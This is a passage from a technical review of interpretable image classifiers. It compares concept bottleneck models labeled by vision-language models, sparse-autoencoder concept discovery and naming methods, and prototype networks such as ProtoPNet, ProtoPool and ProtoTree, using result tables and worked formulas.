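The tests included CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small VLM that answers questions about an image in words. The table compares the models' annotations with the human labels. Precision falls when a model marks concepts that people did not, and recall falls when it misses concepts that people marked.

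| Annotator | Shapes3d precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues helped CLIP by using human labels to set the cutoff between "present" and "absent" for each concept. All three models did badly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple colors, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect its rendered scenes are too unlike the images the models were trained on. If so, a VLM that has learned what a phrase means can still fail to detect the property in an unfamiliar kind of image.

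The high figures on CUB need a different explanation, since CUB's concepts are finer than "red object". The class name in the prompt probably contributed. In the preprint of the same study, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) report that they gave LLaVA the image's class before asking whether the image contained the concept. Since the voted labels follow from the species, a model that has learned the species' field marks can answer without using the image.

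VLG-CBM's procedure could have had a similar effect on Grounding DINO's figures. If the concepts queried for each species came from the voted labels, nearly every box would count as correct, whatever it contained. The figures are also suspiciously good, given that CUB's own annotators agreed with the voted labels only about 82% of the time.

Debole and colleagues then trained a CBM on each kind of annotation and compared it with a CBM trained on human labels. The classifiers often did well regardless of the concepts, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM scored 0.97 to 0.99 for gender on CelebA, slightly above the 0.95 of the CBM trained on human labels. On CUB, Label-free CBM scored 0.68, almost matching the human-labeled model's 0.69. Label-free CBM's backbone had already learned to classify the 200 species, so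 its features contained what the last layer needed. LaBo, the only method without such a backbone, scored 0.27.

The concept scores were much worse. Debole and colleagues tested how disentangled the scores were by predicting the human labels from them and checking whether each score helped to predict only one concept. The result is 1 if every score relates to a single concept and 0 if every score relates equally to all of them.

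| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| LaBo | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

In the CelebA model with LLaVA's labels, for example, the score for "wearing lipstick" also carried information about arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Someone who reads "wearing lipstick" in the model's explanation can't tell which of these features the network detected.

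The paper's figures for concept accuracy are harder to interpret. It reports areas under the ROC curve as low as 0.25 for LaBo on CUB, which would be far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives LaBo an area of 0.66 on CUB, with the same species score of 0.27 as the earlier paper. The earlier figures may be average precision, for which guessing on CUB would give about 0.2. Both papers find that the human-labeled model is the most accurate on CUB, followed by VLG-CBM. In the later paper, their areas are 0.97 and 0.91, and Label-free CBM's is 0.45.

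Debole and colleagues also measured leakage, which is how much better the concept scores predict the class than the human labels do. The human-labeled model did not always have the least leakage. On CUB, it scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored 0.02 or less. On CelebA, the model with LLaVA's labels reached 0.99. The prompt may have contributed, because it gave LLaVA the person's gender before asking about lipstick or a mustache. If the answers depended on the stated gender, the concept detectors would have learned to encode it from the labels. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and VLG-CBM also reached 0.92 on the same dataset.

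### Adding 340 labeled images

*Concepts Worth Having* proposes VH-CBM, a compromise between labeling every image and labeling none. It uses CLIP's feature vectors for the images but not CLIP's matches between images and phrases. People label concepts in 340 training images, which is 0.71% of the training set for Shapes3d and 7.0% for CUB. For each concept, a Gaussian process (a statistical model) then estimates the labels of all other images from those of nearby labeled images in the feature space.

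One image's influence on the model's prediction for another is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²), where d is the distance between their feature vectors and ρ is a length that the model fits to the data. This influence falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of ρ and to about 1% at 3ρ. An image far from every labeled one therefore gets an uncertain score. After a first batch of 40 fully labeled images, VH-CBM uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

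Debole and colleagues tested it on the same three datasets and on photographs of skin lesions. They also replaced CLIP with DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images alone. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, all images labeled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
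| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| CBM, 340 images labeled | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

An ordinary CBM with only 340 labeled images had better concepts than any of the VLM-supervised models on every dataset except CUB, where VLG-CBM did better. This is perhaps the most useful comparison in the paper for someone who has a few days to label images.

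VH-CBM with CLIP features did better still, closing about 80% of the gap between the best VLM-supervised model and the fully labeled CBM on Shapes3d, about 60% on CelebA and about 40% on CUB. On the skin lesions, it slightly outperformed the fully labeled CBM. Much of the improvement comes from the features and the human labels, though. With DINOv3 features, a simple linear classifier trained on 340 labeled images did at least as well as VH-CBM on CelebA and the skin lesions.

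VH-CBM's scores are also better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the VLM-supervised models. When scores are well calibrated, a concept scored at 80% is present about 80% of the time, so a reader can tell which scores to distrust.

Results on two of the datasets may overstate the quality of the concepts. On CUB, photographs of the same species probably lie close together in the feature space, so copying voted labels from neighboring images partly amounts to recognizing the species. That would explain how VH-CBM with DINOv3 could outperform a CBM trained on all the labels. The seven "concepts" for the skin lesions are lesion types, which almost determine whether a lesion is classed as benign or malignant. They are closer to diagnoses than to visible properties such as a blue-white veil. Shapes3d and CelebA provide better evidence because their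 concept labels describe individual images.

### Newer annotators

These comparisons use CLIP (released in 2021), Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA. Debole and colleagues expect that larger VLMs, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, might label concepts better, but left them out because of the computation they require. Labeling with LLaVA took a separate query for every concept in every training image, or about 540,000 queries for CUB and 2 million for Shapes3d. *Concepts Worth Having* likewise compares its method only with models that rely on CLIP or Grounding DINO.

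Some newer methods use larger models. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), the method first extracts concepts from a network's features, then uses multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to summarize and score them. But a stronger model does not necessarily score concepts more faithfully, and the results of Debole and colleagues can't show whether newer VLMs have narrowed the gap to human labels.

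CUB with voted labels would be a poor test of this, because a model can score well on it by recognizing the species. A fairer test would leave the class name out of the prompt, use labels made for individual photographs, and include images that differ from what is typical of the class, such as a female woodpecker without the red crown.

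## What is assumed when concepts are discovered inside a network and named afterwards?

A list of concepts written in advance by people or a language model can include properties that the backbone doesn't detect. Discovery methods avoid this by searching the backbone's feature vectors for recurring directions and naming them afterwards. Every concept is then something the backbone responds to, but someone still has to work out what it represents.

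Discovering concepts inside a network and naming them afterwards assumes that the network stores concepts as directions in its feature space. It also assumes that a second search would find the same directions, and that a short name can describe what each direction responds to.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for the search is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. For a feature vector a, the encoder computes one activation per direction:

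c = ReLU(W a),

where W is a table of learned weights and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the directions p₁, p₂ and so on:

â = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₕpₕ.

Training needs no labels. It minimizes

‖â − a‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second penalizes activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The number of directions h usually exceeds the length of a, because networks seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have entries. Some versions add constants to the encoder and decoder, or replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations.

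Neither term in the SAE's loss depends on whether people can name the directions. Suppose a striped chest adds 2 to the first position of a feature vector and a red crown adds 2 to the second, so that a bird with both has the vector (2, 2). An SAE could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations of 2 and 2, or from the single direction (0.71, 0.71) with an activation of 2.83. Both are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, 2.83 instead of 4. If the two features usually occur together in the training images, the loss is lower with one direction for the pair, and the name "striped chest" would leave out the red crown.

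### Naming a direction with the nearest word

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's features for about three million web images. Their main version uses feature vectors with 1,024 dimensions and an SAE with 8,192 directions. To name each direction, they passed the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP's text encoder and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the direction. They then trained a sparse linear layer to predict classes from the SAE's activations. The SAE and the names stay fixed, so a new dataset needs only a new linear layer.

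| Accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |

The same concepts served all four datasets, and on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, they cost almost no accuracy.

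The result depends on how many concepts may contribute to a prediction. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) rank concepts by the absolute size of their contributions to a logit and count how many it takes to cover 95% of the total. When they held the average count at five, Discover-then-Name's accuracy on ImageNet was 46.7%. Rao and colleagues had reported that explanations with very few concepts reduce accuracy only slightly, but they counted concepts only until the contributions reached 90% of the logit.

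The evidence on the names is mixed. Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the images that most strongly activated each of 15 SAE directions and 9 individual dimensions of CLIP's vector. The raters found the SAE directions more consistent and better named. But ratings were lower for directions that were less similar to their assigned words, and many of the least similar directions had no recognizable common theme.

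In a second test, on scenes with 102 labeled attributes, they compared the predicted attributes with the human labels using the Jaccard index, the share of attributes in either set that appear in both. The SAE scored 18.3% and direct CLIP similarities to the attribute names scored 22.0%, so discovering concepts first did not produce more accurate labels.

A third test was whether people can act on the names. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. The classifier used five concepts per class, which for landbirds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", whose meaning is unclear. Keeping only the concepts named after birds raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, and removing those concepts lowered it to 60.8%. The bird names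 were therefore accurate enough to be useful.

Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the core ideas of the original paper, but not to the extent it presented. Many of the active directions did not match their assigned names, which they consider a lack of faithfulness in the explanations. They proposed a different way of aligning directions with names. Participants in their user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable, though accuracy fell slightly.

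Part of the mismatch may come from the procedure itself, which names a concept using the decoder's direction even though the encoder's weights determine which images activate it. Training tends to align the two but doesn't guarantee that they match.

### Changing the search, the names or the scores

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) uses matrix factorization instead of an SAE. It arranges the feature vectors in a table with one row per image and approximates that table as the product of two tables without negative numbers. One holds the concept directions, and the other holds how much of each concept each image contains. This works with any backbone, whereas naming by the nearest word requires CLIP.

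A new image's concept scores are its similarities to the directions. A gate subtracts a learned threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.30, a similarity of 0.35 becomes 0.05 and a similarity of 0.25 becomes 0. On ImageNet, the gate left an average of 21 of 3,000 concepts active per image, while Label-free CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521. The gated model's accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for Label-free CBM and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, the gated model used about 81 of its 200 concepts per image and was 74.6% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

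Schrodi and colleagues also erased the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw and found that the similarity to a "saw blade" concept fell sharply. This supports the name better than inspecting the top images would, but they present only two such examples.

*Concepts from Representations* changes how concepts are named. A multimodal model describes each of the images that most strongly activate an SAE direction, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model also scores the phrases, and the method discards any that don't describe something visible, aren't useful for the task, or describe only the background.

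The method then stops using the discovered directions. It rebuilds each image's CLIP vector from the text vectors of a few phrases, discards the part the phrases don't reproduce, and uses the phrases' coefficients as concept scores. Accuracy averaged 86.97% over the 11 datasets used for LaBo, about 0.4 points below a linear classifier on the full vectors. In a study with 39 volunteers, these explanations got better ratings than ones built from a language model's prior knowledge of the classes.

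But a phrase can help to rebuild a vector without describing the image. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog, the three phrases that contributed most included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". For a purple coneflower, they included "red and yellow flowers".

De Santis and colleagues keep the SAE's concepts but replace its activations in the final classifier because, they write, a concept name "is only a hypothesis" about what a direction does. GPT-4.1 first names each direction from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, including some chosen to look similar. It then labels up to 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present. They train a new concept layer on these labels.

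With an average of five contributing concepts, this model correctly classified 73.7% of the CUB bird images and 72.2% of the ImageNet images, compared with 76.7% and 76.2% for the original networks. Its lead over Discover-then-Name comes partly from its different backbones, which had already learned to classify those datasets. Naming and labeling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts.

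The new scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels on test images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for the birds, 0.89 for ImageNet and 0.81 for skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues point out that these labels are not ground truth, so the agreement shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

Retraining also means that the explanation describes the new classifier and no longer shows what the original network responded to. Once the new layer has learned from GPT-4.1's labels, its "curved beak" score may fit the name better than the SAE's activation did, but it is a different score.

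### Selecting a small, ordered set

An SAE with thousands of directions contains far more concepts than a task with ten classes needs. In October 2026, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, proposed a way to pick out a few dozen. They first train an ordinary small network, the teacher, to classify images from the same backbone's features. They then build up the concept set in rounds, each of which

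- fits the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and finds the images with the largest remaining errors;
- finds the patches of those images that influence the teacher but not the current concept model;
- adds the concept active in those patches that accounts for most of the remaining error.

Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On this dataset, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

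At every training step, the method cuts the list of concepts off at a random length, so the final classifier learns to work with shortened lists and the first few concepts have to be useful without the rest. At test time, the classifier can take concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer, but needed 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

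| Dataset | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 15 machine types | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 flower species | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

The method used an average of 145 concepts across the six datasets, while random selection used 231 and lost more accuracy. For the skin lesions, the SAE had to be adapted to the task first. Without that step, accuracy was 12.4 points below the teacher's, which suggests that an SAE trained on general web images lacks many of the directions that matter in dermatology.

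Stammer and colleagues warn that the concepts are selected to match the teacher, not to be correct. If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, such as the background, the selected concepts can include it. An explanation that lists the cue would be faithful, and a person checking a few dozen concepts has a reasonable chance of noticing it.

### FaCT: contributions that add up from pixels to logits

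Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed FaCT so that each concept's activation can be divided exactly into contributions from pixels, and each logit exactly into contributions from concepts. They place an SAE at an early, middle or late layer of an image classifier and pass only its reconstruction to the remaining layers, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect the prediction.

All the other layers are of a type called B-cos. An ordinary layer adds constants that belong to none of its inputs, and B-cos layers leave these out. For an input vector x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

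(w·x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity and B is a constant greater than 1. The second factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For a given input, this factor is just a number, so the unit acts like a linear one with rescaled weights.

If w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (5, 0) and B = 2, then w·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The rescaled weights are 0.6 × w = (0.36, 0.48). The first input contributes 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is the whole output, and the second contributes nothing.

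Multiplying the rescaled weights of successive layers gives a single set of weights for the whole stack, valid for that one image. FaCT's SAE fits into the stack because it has no constants either, and its ReLU only multiplies each value by 1 or 0. Two exact sums follow:

- logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts;
- concept activation = sum of the contributions of all pixels.

In one example, an early-layer concept for yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and the pixel contributions map where the yellow is. With SAEs at two layers, the same arithmetic also gives how much an early concept, such as a curve, contributes to a later one, such as a wheel. Adding an SAE to the network lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

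The rescaled weights depend on the concepts, so removing one concept also changes the contributions of others. Unlike the contributions in a linear last layer, these therefore can't be used to predict exactly what happens when a concept changes.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions on 400 images from 50 ImageNet classes by removing concepts from the largest contribution to the smallest and recording how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by either of two approximate importance measures from earlier work. This is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the model uses.

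At early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average feature vector, which the SAE needs to reconstruct any image. When they exempted these concepts from deletion, FaCT's ordering still did best. The model depends heavily on these concepts, but they probably don't correspond to anything a person could point to in a photograph.

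### Are the directions real, and does a second search find them?

Methods that learn concepts from human labels also assume that concepts are directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi–Henry, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that CBMs and SAEs both learn sets of directions in feature space and combine them with nonnegative weights. CBMs use human labels to determine the directions, while SAEs use sparsity.

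SAE directions make more sense to people than the individual positions of a feature vector, which supports the assumption. Rao and colleagues' raters found this, and 38 volunteers in another study found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than single channels of the same network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used a separate vision model to measure how closely the image regions that activate a concept resemble one another. On this scale, where a random concept scores 0, FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37 and single channels 0.09.

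But not every direction is a concept. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) found that most SAE directions in vision models are hard to interpret or of little use for steering the model's output. An SAE may also miss the concepts someone is looking for. Rao and colleagues found no fine-grained concepts such as the body parts of birds, which they attribute to the size and content of the image collection. The backbone may still represent a concept, such as "curved beak", that is missing from the SAE.

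Accurate rebuilding is also weak evidence. It shows that sums of a few directions can approximate the features, but more than one set of directions may do this equally well, as in the example of the chest and the crown.

That would also explain why repeated searches disagree. To compare two SAEs, researchers pair up their directions and average the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical sets score 1. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer with different limits on the number of active concepts, and found scores of 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one. They compare this with the 0.5 that Fel and colleagues found, on other networks and data, for SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the directions recur exactly or that all of them recur loosely. Either way, a second run can give a noticeably different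 vocabulary for the same backbone.

This variation in the discovered concepts doesn't make the explanation unfaithful for a classifier that runs through the SAE, because that classifier did use those concepts. But it undermines the stronger claim that the list shows what the backbone has learned. The reported margins of error can also exclude this variation. De Santis and colleagues averaged three training runs, with a spread of about 0.1 to 0.2 points, but all three used the same annotations and therefore the same discovered concepts.

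### Used by the model but wrongly named

FaCT shows that a concept can contribute to a model's output and still get a misleading name. In one example, the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, and four concepts contributed to the logits for both sports. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe these concepts as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. They also named the concepts automatically, by finding words whose CLIP activations across images were most similar to each concept's. Even after they picked the best of three suggestions for each concept, the names were "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The label doesn't change the fourth concept's contribution to the volleyball logit, but a reader who saw "flexible" instead of "limbs" would misunderstand the mistake.

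Some names are wrong because the vocabulary lacks the right term. Rao and colleagues found two directions named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added the longer phrases for these two types to the vocabulary, each direction got its proper name. When they instead removed "bridge", the nearest words were "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for such bridges. The procedure names every direction, even if no word fits, because a nearest word always exists.

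Other errors arise because certain things often appear together. A concept named "plane" was active in one photograph of an airport terminal, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's misleading associations probably carry over into the discovered concepts. A stronger naming model can also make mistakes. De Santis and colleagues highlighted a region in each image to show GPT-4.1 where a concept was active. For some skin lesions, GPT-4.1 produced names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting had changed how the surrounding skin looked.

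Most naming methods also rely on the images with the highest activations. Rao and colleagues showed their raters only the top four images from each of three datasets. A direction whose top images all show suspension bridges may still respond weakly to cranes or power lines, and those weaker activations also contribute to the logits.

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual checks, CLIP similarity and inspection by eye, don't measure whether a description captures what a concept means. A more direct check is to change the image and see whether the concept's activation changes accordingly. Stammer and colleagues do this with an automated agent that generates or edits images to test, for instance, whether a concept tracks color or shape. Running the agent on a few dozen directions is feasible, but thousands would take too many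 resources. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person review the agent's names, and they leave measuring the names' accuracy to future work.

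## How does a prototype network learn its prototypes?

A concept bottleneck model attaches a name to each score, before or after training. A prototype network uses patches of training photographs instead of names. Its explanations take the form "this part of the image looks like that patch", so nobody has to write a list of concepts or label images with them.

The design depends on three assumptions that the architecture does not guarantee. The first is that training with only class labels produces prototypes of meaningful parts, such as heads and wings, and not of the branches behind them. The second is that patches with similar feature vectors look alike to people. The third is that each vector in the backbone's grid describes the pixels at its own position.

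### From the grid to a logit

ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of its 7-by-7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. For every photograph, the network computes the squared distance d² between each cell and each prototype, which makes 98,000 distances with 2,000 prototypes. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), and passes only the highest similarity for each prototype to the linear layer.

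The logarithm favors very close matches, so one near-exact match can outweigh several loose ones. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1, and 0.01 give similarities of 0.69, 2.40, and 4.61, and an exact match gives 9.21. In the clay-colored sparrow example, the similarities of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Keeping only the highest similarity discards the position of the match. An explanation may show a head prototype matching the bird's head, but the logit would be the same if the match were on the tail.

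### Training the backbone and the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes learn together while the last layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Training minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. To compute the cluster cost, one takes the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of the correct class, and averages this over the images. The separation cost is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign. Suppose that a photograph of a wren has a cell at a squared distance of 0.2 from the nearest wren prototype, and that the nearest prototype of any other species is at 0.5. The photograph adds 0.2 to the cluster cost and −0.5 to the separation cost, so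 training tries to shrink the first distance and increase the second.

The cluster cost requires only that one of the ten wren prototypes be close to some cell, not that the ten differ from one another or lie on the bird. If the wrens in the training photographs usually perch among reeds, a prototype of reeds will satisfy this requirement. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes cover nearly identical wing patterns.

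The separation cost works against the assumption that nearby vectors look alike. Prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers both have yellow feathers. A yellow-feather prototype for one species would also match the other, which raises the separation cost and, through the weight of −0.5, the classification loss. Training can avoid both increases by moving the two species' yellow patches apart in feature space, even if they look the same to a person.

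### Turning a prototype into a training patch

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that need not match any real image. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second stage, called projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class.

Without projection, showing a training patch would only approximate what the network uses. For example, if a prototype lay halfway between the vectors for a wren's head and a wren's wing, the nearest patch might show only the head. Projection replaces the prototype with the head's vector, so the network compares new images with the vector of the patch shown. This gives the explanation a firmer basis than one that labels a discovered direction with the images that activate it most.

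The identity holds for the feature vector but not for the picture that people see. To draw a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the training image and cut out the smallest rectangle containing the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The prediction uses neither the enlargement nor the 5% cutoff. A cell's vector can also depend on pixels far outside the cell, because each layer of the backbone combines information from neighboring positions. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that the heat maps in earlier work are misleading about where parts are.

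Projection could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this for networks whose last-layer weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others. If projection moves the prototypes only slightly, the correct class's logit falls by at most

m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and no other logit rises by more than that. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction is safe if its logit leads by at least twice this amount. With ten prototypes per class, the limit is never below 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so the guarantee covers only predictions with a lead of nearly 14 or more. For comparison, a close match between a red-bellied woodpecker's head and its prototype had a similarity of 6.499. The theorem thus protects only confident predictions, but later measurements on related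 networks found that projection barely affects accuracy.

In the third stage, the backbone and prototypes stay fixed while the last layer learns new weights. Changing the backbone further would alter the training patches' vectors, and the prototypes would no longer be identical to them. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 toward zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this isn't a finch, because it has a wren's crown". Chen and colleagues allow the three stages to repeat.

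With six backbones, ProtoPNet identified 76.1% to 80.2% of the birds in CUB, at most 3.5 percentage points less than the same backbones without prototypes. But Chen and colleagues had removed much of the background by cropping the photographs to the bird, using the bounding boxes that come with the dataset. On full photographs, the three backbones they tried reached 72.7% to 75.7%, about 4 to 6 points less than on the crops. ProtoPNet's best-known results therefore depend on bounding boxes as well as class labels.

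Some prototypes still represented the background. Chen and colleagues found that such prototypes usually have close matches in training images of several classes, so they can be detected and removed automatically.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, so a feature common to 20 species needs 20 prototypes. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges the prototypes that respond most similarly across all the training images. It compares responses rather than distances in feature space because prototypes that look alike can be far apart in that space. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings. Training had kept these prototypes apart, which supports the concern about the separation cost.

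*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) describes ProtoPool, which learns during training which species share prototypes. For CUB, it has a common pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has ten slots to fill from it. Each slot starts with a probability of about 0.005 for every prototype, and training gradually concentrates the probability on one. An extra loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two of a species' slots. Projection then uses the nearest image patch from any species that shares the prototype, so the explanation for a Wilson's warbler may show a patch of a prothonotary warbler.

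ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting the average similarity over the grid from the maximum. If the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, the score is 5.58. A prototype of plain sky, which matches most of the grid, has a high average and therefore a low score. This change hardly affected accuracy, but 40 crowd workers rated the prototypes as more salient, with a mean of 3.66 out of 5 compared with 2.85.

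Nauta, van Bree and Seifert arranged the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree, with one prototype at each branching point (*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, 2020). If the nearest cell of the image is a distance d from the prototype, the image goes right with weight exp(−d) and left with weight 1 − exp(−d). At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the image goes right. Each endpoint of the tree holds a probability for every class, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how much of the image reaches each endpoint.

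ProtoTree doesn't assign its prototypes to classes, and it trains with only the classification loss. Even without a cluster cost, the prototypes were an average distance of 0.002 from a training patch after training. A single projection then left accuracy at 82.2%. In ProtoPool, projection changed accuracy on CUB by at most 0.5 points. At test time, ProtoTree can follow only the more likely branch at each node, so that a prediction depends on about eight prototypes. This lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points.

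The table shows results on CUB that Rymarczyk and colleagues collected for their ProtoPool paper. The models in the last two rows use a backbone trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, which probably accounts for much of their advantage.

| Method | Backbone | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% |
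| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 202 | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 202 | 85.5% |

ProtoPShare lost accuracy, but a ProtoPNet with only 400 prototypes from the start was even less accurate, at 72.6%. ProtoPool shows that about one prototype per species can be enough. But *ProtoSSL*, a 2026 paper on learning prototypes without labels, cites a user study in which people found ProtoPool's shared prototypes significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's.

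A tree can also base a prediction on what is missing from an image. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings could be a sparrow or one of many other species. Nauta and colleagues consider reasoning from absence natural, and it is one reason the tree needs so few prototypes.

ProtoTree still learned from the background. One prototype, a green leaf, separated gray catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. Nauta and colleagues point out that this reveals a bias in the model. The explanation is faithful, but it contradicts the assumption that training on class labels produces prototypes that show parts of the bird.

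### Grouping patches before learning the classes

A classifier can be accurate with prototypes that mix unrelated things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet's losses encourage images of the same class to share prototypes, so a network could give suns and dogs nearly the same vector, use one prototype for both, and still classify every scene correctly. If projection then tied that prototype to a patch showing a dog, a reader would have no reason to think it also represented suns.

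PIP-Net tries to prevent this by learning which patches belong together before it learns the classes. It has no separate prototype vectors. Each position in the backbone's output vectors is a prototype, and a softmax makes the values in each cell add up to 1, so that prototypes compete for the cell. Training makes two altered copies of a photograph, with changes that a person would consider unimportant, and compares the vectors z′ and z″ of matching cells using the loss

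−log(z′ · z″).

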